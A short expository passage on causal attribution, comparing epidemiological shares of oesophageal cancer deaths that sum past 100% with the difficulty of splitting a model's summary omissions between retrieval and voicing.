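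Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates that attribute 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol and smaller shares to three other factors, for a total of 115.8%. If a death required both smoking and alcohol, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts towards both. The paper keeps the total from exceeding 100% by giving combinations of factors their own share, about 33% of deaths, but this relies on several further assumptions.

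The officer can therefore report how often the summary mentions the path with no repair, with each repair alone and with both together, but she shouldn't attribute, say, 60% of the model's omissions to retrieval and 40% to voicing.
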